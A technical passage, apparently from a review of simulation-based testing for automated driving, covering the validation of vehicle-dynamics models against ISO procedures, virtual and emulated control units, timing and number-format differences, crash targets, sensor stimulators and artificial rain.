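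Real drives are also expensive, and a new simulated run rarely resembles a recorded one from start to finish. In *Providing Evidence for the Validity of the Virtual Verification of Automated Driving*, Neurohr, de Graaff and colleagues (2024) try to make each recording useful for more tests. They recreate a recorded drive in the simulator and, if the result is close enough to the recording, store it as validated. A later test run counts as valid if it sufficiently resembles the stored runs. Otherwise the team cannot tell whether it is valid.

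They split the runs in two ways to find more matches. First, they separate parts of the simulation that work independently, such as radar and lidar, and compare each part only on the variables that affect it. They advise starting with all variables and removing one only when it is certainly irrelevant. Second, they cut the runs into short overlapping snippets, each long enough to contain the longest chain of cause and effect that matters for that part. A new run can then be valid because its first seconds resemble one recorded drive and its next seconds resemble another.

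Neurohr and colleagues tested the idea in CARLA on highway scenarios of increasing difficulty, with up to 5,000 stored runs. The splitting allowed the stored runs to cover more new ones. They assumed that the stored runs were valid because they wanted to find out how much data the method needs. The experiment therefore does not measure how often the method accepts a run that would have gone differently on the road. They urge great care, since a run wrongly declared valid could lead to a catastrophe.

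## Vehicle-dynamics models

A vehicle-dynamics model calculates how a car moves in response to steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers can measure its validity more easily than that of any other part of a test bench. Three numbers describe the car's motion at any moment in most cornering manoeuvres: the yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis; the lateral acceleration; and the sideslip angle, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. Cars with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, already have sensors for the first two. A steering robot can repeat the same steering on every run, and engineers can feed the recorded steering into the model. The physics is also well understood, except for the tyres, whose grip varies with load, temperature, wear and road surface.

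### What the single-track model leaves out

At constant speed, the single-track model, with its one wheel per axle, needs only two equations of motion:

m · a = F_f + F_r

J · dω/dt = l_f · F_f − l_r · F_r

The sideways forces of the front and rear tyres, F_f and F_r, give the car's mass m a lateral acceleration a. They also change the car's yaw rate ω whenever the two forces, multiplied by their distances l_f and l_r from the centre of gravity, do not balance. J is the car's resistance to this change.

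A tyre produces sideways force when it rolls in a slightly different direction from the one in which it points. The angle between the two is the slip angle α. In the simplest version of the model, the force is proportional to this angle, F = C · α, where C is the stiffness of the tyres on that axle. On a circle of radius R, the front wheels then need a steering angle of

δ = L/R + K · a, with K = (m/L) · (l_r/C_f − l_f/C_r)

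where L is the distance between the axles.

The force of a real tyre levels off near its limit, and a simple formula for this is F = F_max · tanh(C·α/F_max). The table compares the two tyre formulas for an invented car on a dry circle with a radius of 100 m. The car weighs 1,500 kg, its axles are 2.7 m apart, and its tyres can provide at most 10 m/s² of acceleration. Its centre of gravity is 1.2 m behind the front axle and 0.55 m above the road, its left and right wheels are 1.55 m apart, and its tyre stiffness is 100,000 N/rad at the front and 120,000 N/rad at the rear.

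| Lateral acceleration | Speed | Steering angle, proportional tyres | Steering angle, saturating tyres | Share of weight on the outer wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 62 km/h | 2.02° | 2.04° | 61% |
| 5 m/s² | 80 km/h | 2.34° | 2.42° | 68% |
| 8 m/s² | 102 km/h | 2.82° | 3.30° | 79% |

At 3 m/s² the difference is negligible. At 8 m/s² the model with proportional tyres needs about half a degree less steering, so in a swerve the simulated car would turn more sharply than the real one. The illustrative limit of ±3 m/s² in the cut-in example is therefore plausible for this kind of model. In *An Applied Review of Simulation Validation Approaches on a Vehicle Dynamics Model*, a 2021 report for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, Salaani, Rao and colleagues likewise suggest that a linear model may be good enough for navigation below 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²).

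The basic single-track model also omits load transfer, the shift of weight to the outer wheels in a bend. A tyre's grip grows more slowly than its load, so the outer tyres gain less grip than the inner ones lose. If the friction coefficient falls by 0.05 for every extra 1,000 N of load, the example car loses about 1% of its total grip at 3 m/s² and 6% at 8 m/s².

A double-track model represents the four wheels separately, so it can include load transfer. This improves accuracy only if the tyre formula depends on load. If lateral force were proportional to slip angle with constant stiffness, a double-track model would need almost the same steering angle as the single-track model and would be just as inaccurate in a hard swerve.

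"Single-track" and "double-track" describe only part of a model. ISO 11010-1 (ISO, 2022) classifies models by subsystem. The draft (ISO, 2020) gave separate class numbers to the body, tyres, suspension, steering, brakes, powertrain, aerodynamics and road surface. For the body, the draft's class 1.2 is the single-track model, 1.3 adds lateral load transfer, 2.1 has separate bodies for the car and its wheels, and 3.1 also calculates the movement of the suspension parts. The user decides which class a test needs. The class identifies the effects a model includes, but a class 3.1 model with the wrong tyre data can be less accurate than a class 1.2 model with well-measured parameters.

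### How ISO compares a model with a car

ISO has separate validation procedures for different manoeuvres. The basic one, ISO 19364 (ISO, 2016), covers steady cornering in passenger cars, and ISO confirmed it in August 2023. The car either drives around a circle at increasing speeds or holds its speed while a robot turns the steering wheel by at most 13.5° per second. Because nothing changes quickly, the model does not have to include shock absorbers or the delay in the tyres' response.

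ISO 19365 (2016), which ISO has since confirmed, covers the sine with dwell, a severe swerve that regulators use to test stability control. A robot steers one way and then the other in a 0.7 Hz sine wave, holding the steering wheel still for half a second at the second peak. The car coasts from 80 km/h, and the steering amplitude increases with each run.

ISO (2021) added ISO 22140 for the car's response to sudden or repeated steering. ISO's review of this edition closed in September 2026. ISO (2025) circulated a draft of a fourth procedure, ISO 23985, which covers gentle weaving about the straight-ahead position. This is closer to everyday lane keeping than the driving covered by the other three.

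| Procedure | Manoeuvre | Quantities compared | Tolerance | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 19364 | Steady cornering up to the limit | Steering, sideslip and roll angles, each plotted against lateral acceleration | A band around the simulated curve, with a fixed margin and a percentage | Measurements from at least three runs lie inside the band |
| ISO 19365 | Sine with dwell | Yaw rate and lateral acceleration at specified moments | From ±15% for the first peak of the yaw rate to ±25% for the second | Each value is within its tolerance. The model should already have passed ISO 19364 |
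| ISO 22140 | Step, single-sine, random, pulse or continuous-sine steering, normally at 100 km/h | Response times and overshoot, or the size and delay of the response at each frequency | Percentages for single values, bands for frequency curves | It stays within tolerance in at least one test of each kind |
| ISO 23985 (draft) | Weaving at 0.2 Hz, normally at 100 km/h | 21 values, such as the delay between steering and yaw rate | 15% for each | All relevant values are within tolerance |

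In ISO 19364, the simulation defines a band and the measurements must fall inside it. This is still close to judging a plot by eye, although everyone now uses the same band. Salaani and colleagues point out that people set the band's limits subjectively.

One study used three methods to assess a model of a truck weighing almost 12 tonnes: the ISO 19364 band, a 95% confidence interval from repeated runs, and an estimate of the probability that the model's error stays within a chosen tolerance. The three methods gave consistent results for cornering. The ISO band could not be used for braking because ISO 19364 covers only lateral motion.

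The probability method can hide errors that occur in only part of a recording. If a car drives straight for eight seconds of a ten-second recording, a model that ignores steering is within tolerance about 80% of the time. Salaani and colleagues therefore combine the method with calculations for gentle cornering.

The ISO draft for weaving calculates error in an unusual way, dividing the difference between model and car by the simulated value because that value contains no measurement noise. A model may therefore exceed the measured value by 17.6% but fall short of it by only 13%. In one of ISO's two worked examples, the simulated yaw delay is 0.067 s and the measured one is 0.078 s. The error is 16.4%, which is too large. Dividing the difference by the measured value would give 14.1%, and the model would pass on this point.

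That example fails on six of the 21 values. ISO lets the team either improve the model or justify a wider tolerance, which the team must state in its report. A claim that a model is "validated to ISO" is therefore incomplete without the tolerances. Twelve of the 21 values concern the torque at the steering wheel, which matters much less to software that commands a steering angle than to a human driver, so a team testing automated driving could reasonably concentrate on the other nine.

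### Approving stability control by simulation

Authorities have also accepted simulation longer in vehicle dynamics than in any other field. Riedmaier and colleagues cite UN Regulation No. 140, on electronic stability control, among the rules that allow computer simulation if the manufacturer validates the model. The manufacturer physically tests one car and may then use simulation to show that other variants of the same type, such as an estate version with more weight at the back, comply.

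Most of the model stays the same, and the manufacturer can measure what changes, such as the weight and tyre size. The simulation must include the stability control system, and ISO allows engineers to connect the real control unit.

The tolerances can still affect the verdict. The regulation requires the yaw rate to be at most 35% of its second peak one second after the steering ends. If a real variant's yaw rate is still at 42%, the variant fails. But a model that overestimates the second peak by 25% and is otherwise accurate predicts about 34%, so the variant passes in simulation. A manufacturer that relies on simulation therefore needs either a margin between its results and the legal limit or a much smaller error than ISO allows.

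ISO has since become more cautious about variants. The 2016 procedures are explicitly intended to validate a simulation for variants of the tested car, but the draft for weaving excludes extension to further variants from its scope.

### Wrong equations or wrong parameter values

When a model misses its tolerance, the cause may be its equations or their parameter values. A good match doesn't prove that the parameter values are correct, because their errors can cancel each other out.

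In the example car, K depends on the difference between a front-tyre term and a rear-tyre term, so it hardly changes if an engineer sets the front stiffness 20% too low and the rear stiffness 27% too low. The simulated car then needs almost the right steering angle on every circle, as long as the tyres' lateral force stays proportional to slip angle. But at a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², its sideslip angle is wrong by almost 0.4°, and it responds too slowly to a sudden turn of the steering wheel. Comparing only the steering angle would not reveal these errors, which is one reason ISO 19364 requires comparing several quantities.

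Viehof and Winner's statistical method validates a model and its parameter set separately. It would expose this error because the team would check the stiffness in the model against measurements from a tyre test rig. According to Schütt and colleagues, Rosenberger and colleagues adapted the method for sensor models.

Validating the parameters separately requires measurements that many teams lack. Tyre data are expensive, so teams often calibrate the tyre parameters on a test drive instead. ISO forbids changing input data to improve the match, but allows adjusting them to match actual test conditions, such as road friction. Near the handling limit, this exception still allows large changes to the result, because grip affects it more than almost anything else in the model.

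### When the driving software steers

All the ISO procedures are open-loop, so nothing corrects the simulated car if it drifts. This makes its motion easy to compare, but not its position. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² in lateral acceleration puts the car 5 m off after ten seconds. Salaani and colleagues therefore do not compare positions in such tests.

In automated driving, the software detects drift and steers against it, so a model error that causes a large drift in an open-loop test may move the car only a few centimetres off its path in a closed loop. But a steering delay that shifts an open-loop curve by a fraction of a second can make the car oscillate in a closed loop. A model can therefore do well in open-loop tests and badly in closed-loop tests, or the reverse.

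In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with a driverless race car. Their reference was the car's fastest lap at Monza in June 2023, with speeds up to 267 km/h and lateral accelerations up to 15 m/s². They had the same control software drive a detailed model of the car along the same planned path, then simplified the model one feature at a time. They ran each version 30 times because the programs run in parallel with varying timing, so even identical simulations gave slightly different results.

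They compared how far the car strayed from the planned path, both at the worst point and over the whole lap:

| Version of the model | Average error in the largest deviation | Mismatch over the whole lap |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | About 0.1 m | Baseline |
| Without load transfer | About 0.2 m | 9% lower |
| Single-track | 0.3 to 0.4 m | Over 75% higher |
| Simplified tyre formula | 0.3 to 0.4 m | Over 75% higher |
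| Linear tyres | 0.3 to 0.4 m | Three times as high |

Almost all the versions underestimated the real car's largest deviation. Load transfer mattered less than the tyre formula, as in the circle example. The version without load transfer even scored slightly better over the whole lap, so the ranking of the models depends partly on the metric.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by simplifying the model. The researchers did not have the tyre data, so they fitted the detailed model's tyre parameters to the recorded lap and then tested the model on the same lap. They did not refit the simplified models. A team using a single-track model would normally tune it, and might get closer to reality than these figures suggest. The race car's rear wheels are also locked together, which resists turning. A single-track model cannot represent this effect, but most road cars don't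 have it. The real data cover only one lap, so it is unknown how much the car's deviation would vary from lap to lap.

In a second experiment, Sagmeister and colleagues scaled the speed up and down and compared each simplified version with the detailed model, because they had no real laps at those speeds. They also tried the detailed model with 10% less tyre grip. Near the limit, this change had more than 18 times the effect of any simplification, but in gentle driving it had the least effect of all the changes. So for an emergency manoeuvre, a team should measure the tyres before refining the suspension model.

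The errors from leaving out the delay of the steering, brakes and engine, using a single-track model, and simplifying the tyre formula did not shrink at lower accelerations. This is a problem for a validity domain such as "up to 3 m/s²", which is justified only if a simple model becomes accurate when the car drives gently. In a closed loop, the model may also need to match the real car's delay. The control software in these experiments was designed to cope with disturbances, and the researchers expect that the differences could be larger with a simpler controller.

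They also write that no standardised procedure exists for validating a vehicle-dynamics model. ISO procedures do exist for single manoeuvres, but there is no equivalent for a car that steers itself. Sagmeister and colleagues had to choose their own metrics and had no accepted threshold for them.

### Conditions that the manoeuvres do not cover

ISO describes each procedure as covering only "one small part" of a car's handling, and the remaining parts include much of what an automated car encounters on an ordinary winter day.

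**Low friction.** A proportional tyre formula is accurate while the tyre uses a small share of its available grip. If 3 m/s² is the limit on a dry road, where the grip allows about 10 m/s², that share is 30%. On other surfaces, the same share gives a much lower limit. With typical grip values, the tightest bend a car can take at 80 km/h inside the domain is:

| Surface | Available grip | Limit of the model | Tightest bend at 80 km/h |
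|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 10 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 165 m |
| Wet asphalt | 7 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² | 235 m |
| Packed snow | 3 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² | 550 m |
| Ice | 1 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² | 1,650 m |

On ice, even a gentle motorway bend is outside the domain, so a single limit in m/s² is safe only if the domain also specifies the surface. A limit expressed as a share of the grip would cover all four rows, and a monitor could check it easily because the engineer sets the grip in the simulation.

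**Worn and cold tyres.** ISO acknowledges that the tyres on the test car and the measuring rig differ in wear and age, and that this is difficult to account for. In its weaving draft, it warns that the tyre characteristics that affect steering near the centre keep changing, especially over the first few thousand kilometres. Test teams warm up the tyres before measuring, but an automated taxi has cold tyres when it leaves its depot in January and worn ones after a year of service. If either changes the grip by 10%, the results from Monza suggest that the resulting error in an emergency manoeuvre could be larger than the error from using a simpler model.

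The ISO tests take place on flat, uniform surfaces and do not require a tyre model that can handle bumps. A pothole in a bend can briefly unload a tyre and take away its grip, and a model that has passed all the ISO tests may still predict this wrongly. Salaani and colleagues make the same point about models validated for steering and braking.

Tests validate a model only for the steering frequencies they contain. Salaani and colleagues put the upper limit of measurable sideways response at about 4 Hz for cars and 3 Hz or less for heavy vehicles. The weaving test uses 0.2 Hz and the sine-with-dwell test 0.7 Hz. The random and pulse inputs of ISO 22140 cover higher frequencies, but the analysis of such tests is suitable only up to a sideways acceleration of about 0.3 to 0.4 g, where the tyres still behave linearly. These procedures therefore provide little evidence about a model's validity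 when high frequency and high acceleration occur together, as when driving software makes several small steering corrections per second during a hard swerve.

None of the four procedures includes braking while cornering. A model can pass separate braking and cornering tests and still be wrong when the car does both, because the tyres share their grip between the two. Salaani and colleagues recommend additional manoeuvres, such as braking in a turn. They also suggest plotting the range of lengthwise and sideways accelerations the model is intended to cover, together with the highest steering frequency, so that a team can see which parts of that range its tests have reached.

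## Emulated control units and other stand-in hardware

Many tests run the driving software on a different computer from the one that will go into the car. The series control unit, the one intended for production, may not exist yet, or there may be too few early samples. Engineers then use a development unit or a program on an ordinary computer. Even if the software is identical, the car may behave differently because the substitute computes faster, receives its inputs earlier or rounds numbers in another way.

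### Two meanings of "emulated"

People use "emulated ECU" for both hardware and software substitutes. Steimle and colleagues reserve "emulated" for hardware. Their 2019 example is a rapid-prototyping control unit, a programmable computer that replaces the production unit.

Software engineers call a program that imitates a processor an emulator. *Evaluation of SiL Testing Potential* (Keil, Tschorn and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this sense when it describes the most detailed virtual ECUs as emulating the entire hardware. Below, "emulated" refers only to physical stand-ins, not virtual ECUs.

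Reaction times from a development unit are measured on real hardware, but that hardware differs from the series unit. A virtual ECU may execute exactly the same instructions as the series unit, but the time they take is an assumption built into the emulator.

### Five levels of virtual ECU

The software of a control unit has several layers. Under AUTOSAR, the car industry's standard for this software, the application software at the top makes decisions such as how hard to brake. A runtime environment passes data between its components. Below it, the basic software provides services such as communication and fault storage, and drivers at the very bottom operate the chip. In 2020, prostep ivip defined five levels of virtual ECU by how many of these layers are the production version:

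| Level | What runs | What a test can show | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A model of a control function, or code generated from it | Whether the control idea works | Mistakes in the production code |
| 1 | Production application code on a simulated runtime environment | Logic of the application | Diagnosis, stored settings, complete bus messages |
| 2 | The same, plus simulated basic software | How the application works with services such as communication | Mistakes in the production basic software |
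| 3 | Production application and basic software, with simulated drivers | Fault codes, stored settings and, if the supplier supports them, bus messages | Drivers, electrical faults, exact timing |
| 4 | The unchanged production binary on a simulated processor | Drivers, interrupts, installing the software, approximate timing | Exact timing, durability of the components |

Up to level 3, engineers usually compile the source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions, for the desktop computer's processor. At level 4, they use the same compiler as for the car. *FMI Meets SystemC* (2025) describes how this lets teams test the unmodified software while the chip is still being designed. A level 4 unit does not simulate roads or traffic, so the paper also describes connecting one to a test tool that supplies data about the surroundings and checks the unit's responses.

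The level numbers are less precise than they look. NI's *vECU Abstraction Levels*, documentation from a test-equipment maker, already puts the production binary on a simulated processor at level 3 and reserves level 4 for units that also imitate the surrounding hardware. Of the five suppliers Keil and colleagues studied, two placed their product between levels 2 and 3. Another called its product level 2 because the unit exchanged only simple signal values, although almost all of its code was original. Keil and colleagues therefore propose adding a "c" to the level if the unit exchanges complete bus messages and an "m" if users can access its permanent memory.

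Keil and colleagues also tried representative test cases for a brake control system with about 18,000 requirements. With a level 3 unit that exchanged bus messages, it was technically possible to test about 80% of the requirements. The unit could not test encryption or the protocol of the wheel-speed sensors, and it covered diagnosis only in part. Keil and colleagues did not investigate how closely the unit reproduced the logic and timing of the real one, so the 80% does not show how often the two would give the same result. Their method is also specific to AUTOSAR Classic, whereas automated driving often runs on AUTOSAR Adaptive, which has a different architecture.

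Loitz, Hermann and Hruschka (2025), in *Functional Twin*, are more cautious about brakes. At the parts maker AUMOVIO, they built virtual versions of a unit that opens and closes a car's boot. The unit measures the motor's current several times during the movement so it can stop the lid if something is trapped. They consider a level 3 virtual unit, whose simulated components respond instantly, often sufficient for such software. They exclude electronic stability control from this assessment because its software has to apply brake pressure, monitor the wheels and release the pressure in a precisely timed loop.

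These findings are compatible because many brake system requirements concern logic. For example, one function dries the discs by lightly applying the brakes at intervals when the wipers are on. A level 3 unit can show whether this function starts under the right conditions, but it provides poor evidence of whether the pressure drops quickly enough when a wheel is about to lock. The validity domain of a virtual ECU therefore depends on the requirement as well as the driving conditions.

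### Execution time and bus delays

Suppose the driving software sends commands every 50 ms, and one calculation takes 45 ms on a development unit and 55 ms on the slower series unit. The development unit sends the command after 50 ms. The series unit misses that slot and sends the command after 100 ms, so a 10 ms difference in computing time delays the command by 50 ms.

At 120 km/h, a car travels about 1.7 m in 50 ms. If the simulated car brakes from that speed at 8 m/s² and stops just short of a stationary obstacle, a real car that brakes equally hard but 50 ms later would hit the obstacle at about 19 km/h. The test would give false confidence even though the software, the vehicle model and the scenario were all correct.

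Virtual ECUs can also hide errors that depend on the order of events. Keil and colleagues point out that a series unit often has several processor cores working in parallel and handling interrupts, while a desktop computer running a virtual ECU generally executes one task at a time. Suppose one task writes the distance to the car ahead and another reads it. On the series unit, the second task may occasionally run first and use a value that is 50 ms old, which is an error of 0.7 m if the gap is closing at 50 km/h. A virtual ECU that always runs the writing task first will never show this error, however often the test is repeated.

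Level 4 units represent time better, but often only roughly. A common method is to count instructions and assume that each takes equally long. At one nanosecond each, 20 million instructions take 20 ms. If 1% of them wait another 100 ns for data from memory, the real processor needs 40 ms. The emulator can therefore calculate every value correctly and still underestimate the execution time by half. *Toward Automated Virtual Electronic Control Unit (ECU) Twins* (Dingler and Boenke, 2026) cites a finding by Jünger and colleagues that users of QEMU, a widely used processor emulator, have to choose between higher speed and instruction-accurate timing.

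The network inside the car also adds delay. On a CAN bus, the most common type, only one message can travel at a time, and more urgent messages go first. At 500 kbit/s, a message with eight bytes of data takes about 0.25 ms, so a command that waits for twenty others arrives about 5 ms late.

Until recently, the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), the usual format for exchanging simulation models between tools, had no standard way to represent network communication between virtual ECUs. Keil and colleagues considered it unsuitable for complete bus messages. The FMI Project's *FMI Layered Standard for Network Communication 1.0 released* (2025) describes an extension with two options. The simpler one passes values directly between virtual ECUs, as if the network had unlimited capacity and no delay, so a team that uses it cannot draw conclusions about bus delays. The other transports complete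 messages and can model limited capacity, priorities and delays. Version 1.0 supports complete messages only for the CAN family, with Ethernet and FlexRay in a test version.

A virtual ECU may also run more slowly than the real one, as long as the rest of the simulation waits for it. But if engineers connect it to physical control units, it has to run at least as fast as real time because those units do not slow down to match it.

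### Inputs that the rest of the car would supply

The software in an electronic control unit (ECU) stores a fault if messages from the rest of the vehicle do not arrive at fixed intervals. Keil and colleagues write that when a virtual ECU simply reads its inputs at every simulation step, the software cannot detect whether a message arrived on time. The supplier therefore either switches off the fault detection or adds code that gives each input an artificial interval.

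If the supplier switches the detection off, a test cannot show how the car reacts to a failed sensor. For example, where the real car would ask the driver to take over because the radar has stopped sending, the virtual ECU may keep using the last distance it received. If the supplier adds code instead, that code is not part of the product and may contain its own mistakes.

Stored settings are also inputs, so a virtual ECU needs the same settings and control parameters as the car. For example, the software of a stability control unit may include a trailer-stabilising function in every car but activate it only if the unit's memory records a tow bar. With the wrong entry, the team tests a different variant. Keil and colleagues mention that engineers can copy the memory of a physical unit to help validate the virtual one. The settings of a development unit also need checking, since it may still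 hold the parameters of an earlier software version.

### Number formats and graphics chips

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and the computer rounds it down to 100,000,000. If the computer subtracts first, it gets 1. Graphics chips divide long sums among many arithmetic units, and the order of the additions can vary with the chip and the software library.

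In a neural network that recognises objects, the resulting differences are usually tiny, but they matter if a score is close to a threshold. If the network reports a pedestrian at scores above 0.5, a pedestrian who scores 0.5001 on a workstation and 0.4999 in the car is reported only on the workstation. Most images don't produce borderline scores, but a test that searches for the limits of the system will produce more borderline scores than ordinary driving does.

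The differences are larger if the car uses a simpler number format to save time and power. Many networks calculate in 32-bit numbers during development and in 8-bit integers in the car. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so engineers choose the range these values cover, usually by running sample images through the network. If the range is 0 to 12.75, the steps are 0.05 wide. An intermediate result of 3.02 then becomes 3.00, and one of 15 becomes 12.75.

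If the sample images included no low sun, glare may produce many values above the range, and the 8-bit network may deviate most from the original in the situation being tested. A bench that runs the 32-bit version would not reveal this deviation. Running the 8-bit version on the bench removes most of the difference, but the team still has to check that both computers round in the same way.

### Comparing a stand-in with the target unit

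ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, allows tests on substitutes for the target control unit. Part 6 of the 2018 edition, on software, requires the environment for testing software units to suit the test objectives, taking the target environment into account. If developers test outside the target environment, they must analyse the differences between the two environments, and between the two versions of the code, to specify further tests on the target. One difference the standard mentions is the processors' word length. The standard sets no limit on how far test results from the two environments may differ.

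Engineers usually look for such differences with a back-to-back test, giving the stand-in and the target the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The test can cover anything from one instruction to a whole drive.

Dingler and Boenke had an AI coding model write a simulated processor for ARMv8, a widely used instruction set, and checked it against a trusted simulator. Short test programs loaded known values, executed a single instruction on both and compared the registers (the processor's small storage cells), the status flags, the position in the program and any changes in memory. The coding model used the differences to correct its program until the two agreed across the full instruction set.

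This is good evidence that the instructions are correct, but the reference was another simulator, so any errors in it carry over. The comparisons also guided the corrections, so an independent check would need other programs, preferably ones in which several cores and interrupts interact. Dingler and Boenke report that differences from recordings of real hardware shrank over several rounds of correction, but they give no figures. They leave the modelling of real-time limits and most surrounding hardware to future work.

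To compare timing, engineers record when each task starts and ends on both units. Suppose five runs take 22, 24, 25, 27 and 42 ms on the series unit and 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 ms on the stand-in. The area metric described earlier gives a difference of 6 ms, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 0.2 m. But the slowest run on the series unit took 18 ms longer than the slowest on the stand-in, or 0.6 m of travel. Dingler and Boenke note that safety arguments for automated driving depend on upper limits for the delay from sensor to actuator. The slowest run therefore matters more than the average, but five runs are unlikely to include the worst case.

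Published figures for this gap are scarce. Dingler and Boenke cite Kim and colleagues, who found that task timing on a level 4 unit was close to that on the target, but give no numbers. Loitz and colleagues give no accuracy figures for their own prototypes. They call the timing at level 4 approximate and still consider final validation on real hardware mandatory.

In *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*, Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues compared whole simulated drives with real ones at Daimler Truck. Their bench ran the production application code of a truck's driver-assistance unit with simplified basic software. The scenarios included approaching a stationary car at highway speed and turning right while a pedestrian walked beside the truck. They counted a simulated and a real run as equivalent if all pass/fail criteria agreed, such as whether the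 system warned and braked, and if the differences in position, speed and heading stayed below thresholds. They derived the thresholds from how much repeated runs on the proving ground differed.

| Scenario | Real runs | Same pass/fail results | Equivalent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to a stationary car | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Right turn beside a pedestrian | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Approach with a deliberate sensor error in the simulation | 5 | 5 | 0 |

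In the right turn, the system braked in simulation but failed to brake in one of the three proving-ground runs, and the driver had to step in. A team relying on the simulation would have missed this failure. In the last row, Reisgys and colleagues tested the method itself by adding an error to the simulated distance measurement, which made the truck brake earlier. All the pass/fail results still matched those of the real runs, and only the comparison of the trajectories revealed the error.

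The thresholds are uncertain because they rest on five and three runs. The method stretches the time axes to align the two drives before comparing them, so a delay shows up only if it changes the truck's speed or position along the way. The result applies to the whole bench, so a mismatch may come from the virtual ECU, the vehicle model or the sensor model.

### Crash targets and sensor stimulators

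Engineers can check a physical stand-in for another road user much more directly, by measuring the signal it returns. The ISO 19206 series specifies soft targets that represent cars, pedestrians and cyclists and that a test car can hit without serious damage. The requirements cover size, shape and colour, which matter to cameras, as well as how strongly the target reflects infrared light and radar waves. The measured radar reflection has to stay between an upper and a lower limit, which work like acceptance thresholds. The distances and angles of the measurements are part of the target's validity domain.

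The validity domain of a dummy car used as a test target may be narrower than a test needs. The target can reflect the right amount of radar energy overall but from the wrong places, which matters more to a radar that can distinguish individual parts of a car. A target that meets its specified limits when dry may fail them when its fabric is soaked. If the driving software uses brake lights or turned front wheels to predict what a car will do, a target without them gives it less warning than a real car would.

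A sensor stimulator feeds an artificial signal to a real sensor. A radar stimulator receives the radar's signal and returns a copy, delayed to represent an object's distance and shifted slightly in frequency to represent its speed. The echo from an object 20 m away takes 133 nanoseconds. A device that cannot respond in less than 50 nanoseconds cannot represent anything closer than 7.5 m, so a test with a car cutting in 5 m ahead is outside its validity domain.

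For a camera, the device may be a screen in front of the lens. A screen cannot get as bright as the sun, so it is unsuitable for testing glare. At 60 images a second, each image stays on screen for about 17 ms, during which a car at 120 km/h travels almost 0.6 m. The images come from a simulation, which needs its own validation.

### How much rain is artificial rain?

Test facilities usually describe artificial rain by the intensity set on the equipment. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements by the ROADVIEW project at two European facilities, which show how far the setting can be from the actual rain:

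| Facility | Set intensity (mm/h) | Measured average (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, outdoor | 10 | 8.7 |
| | 25 | 17.4 |
| | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| | 50 | 39 |
| | 101 | 83 |
| | 175 | 139 |

Artificial rain of the right intensity can still affect a lidar differently from natural rain, because its drops can differ in size and speed. If the same amount of water falls in drops of half the diameter, the drops together block twice as much light. If they also fall at half the speed, twice as many are in the air at any moment. A fine, slow spray can therefore impair a lidar four times as much as natural rain of the same intensity. Xia and colleagues found many such small, slow drops in artificial rain. They also cite an experiment by Montalban and colleagues in which a lidar detected fewer points on a target as the rain became heavier, but more again at 120 mm/h. Montalban and colleagues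 attributed the increase to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops.

Xia and colleagues measured the rain at a single "drizzle" setting at 45 points in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long. Their instrument counted the drops by size and speed. As a reference, they used more than 10,000 one-minute measurements of natural rain from a year in Zhengzhou, China. They then assessed several straight paths along the lane:

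1. At each point on a path, they compared the drops with those in natural rain of about the same intensity, which gave a similarity score w. A perfect match would score 1.
2. They calculated the path's equivalent rainfall, R = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where Rᵢ is the intensity at each point. Points with unnatural drops count for less.
3. They estimated an uncertainty from how much the intensity varied along the path, and widened it if the drops were unnatural.
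4. They placed a dummy 20 m from a lidar and widened the uncertainty further if the number or brightness of the detected points differed from what the same type of lidar had recorded in real rain.

| Path | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Similarity of the drops to natural rain |
|---|---|---|
| I | 8.4 ± 1.0 | 0.49 |
| II | 13.2 ± 1.8 | 0.23 |
| III | 13.0 ± 1.6 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.5 ± 0.3 | 0.43 |
| V | 5.5 ± 0.9 | 0.69 |
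| VI (between IV and V) | 8.3 ± 0.3 | 0.46 |

One setting therefore produced rain equivalent to between 5.5 and 13.2 mm/h. Path IV had twice as much rain as path V, about half a metre away. Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI, where the rain was steady and the lidar responded much as it does in real rain. Path V had the most natural drops, but the lidar detected far more points on the dummy than it would in real rain.

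The study covers one facility, one setting and one type of lidar, and its natural rain reached only 20 mm/h, far below the heavier settings in the first table. The uncertainties depend on weighting factors the researchers chose, so they are not statistical confidence intervals. The method ranks the paths but doesn't set a limit on how unnatural the rain can be before a test becomes worthless, and both recommended paths have similarity scores below 0.5.

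### Validity metrics for emulated elements since 2022

In the 2022 journal version of their paper, Steimle and colleagues wrote that they were not aware of any efforts to develop validity metrics for emulated elements. Xia and colleagues have since developed a method that quantifies the difference between artificial rain and measurements of real rain, although it still lacks an acceptance threshold. For crash targets, ISO limits, some of them older than the paper, already partly served this purpose. These limits apply to the target as a product, so a test team still has to decide whether they are strict enough for its sensors and scenario.

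Emulated control units still seem to lack a generally accepted metric. Instruction tests, timing records and comparisons of whole drives each cover one aspect, and nobody appears to have combined them into a stated validity domain for a particular unit. Steimle and colleagues note that automated selection of test benches would, strictly speaking, have to reject every element without an objectively determined validity domain. Under that rule, it could select only benches with the series control unit, which is often unavailable early in development, when teams most need a substitute.

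## Sensor models compared with real sensor signals

Engineers can judge a vehicle-dynamics model by a few curves, such as yaw rate and lateral acceleration. They cannot check a lidar model point by point, because a high-resolution lidar can measure more than 400,000 points ten times a second and never measures exactly the same points twice. Instead, they compare a chosen property of the output, and so miss errors in its other properties.

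### Raw signals, detections and object lists

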